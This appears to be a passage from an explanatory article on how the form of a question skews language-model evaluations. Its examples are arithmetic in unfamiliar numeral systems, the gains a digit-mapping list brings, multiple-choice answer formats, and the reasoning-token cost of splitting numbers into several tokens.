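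But a large model can still fail because of how a question looks. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 arithmetic problems in 20 numeral systems besides the familiar one. Accuracy fell by 66 to 87 percent on average, depending on the model. Yet in a separate test, the models converted 77 to 92 percent of such numerals into familiar digits.

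A list matching each unfamiliar digit to a familiar one helped the models more than any other change to the prompt. The list doesn't explain how to add or multiply, so providing it is much closer to removing an obstacle than to giving a hint. A researcher who tested the models only in Thai or Tamil numerals would have badly underestimated their arithmetic.

Answer format also matters for some newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher on the nested-belief test by You and colleagues when the questions were multiple choice. The control with a plausible wrong answer could help measure how much of that gain came from eliminating options.

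A model that can reason at length may overcome an obstacle by doing more work. Its score may not drop at all, but it takes longer and costs more to run. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that leading models needed a great many reasoning tokens even for basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens made this worse.
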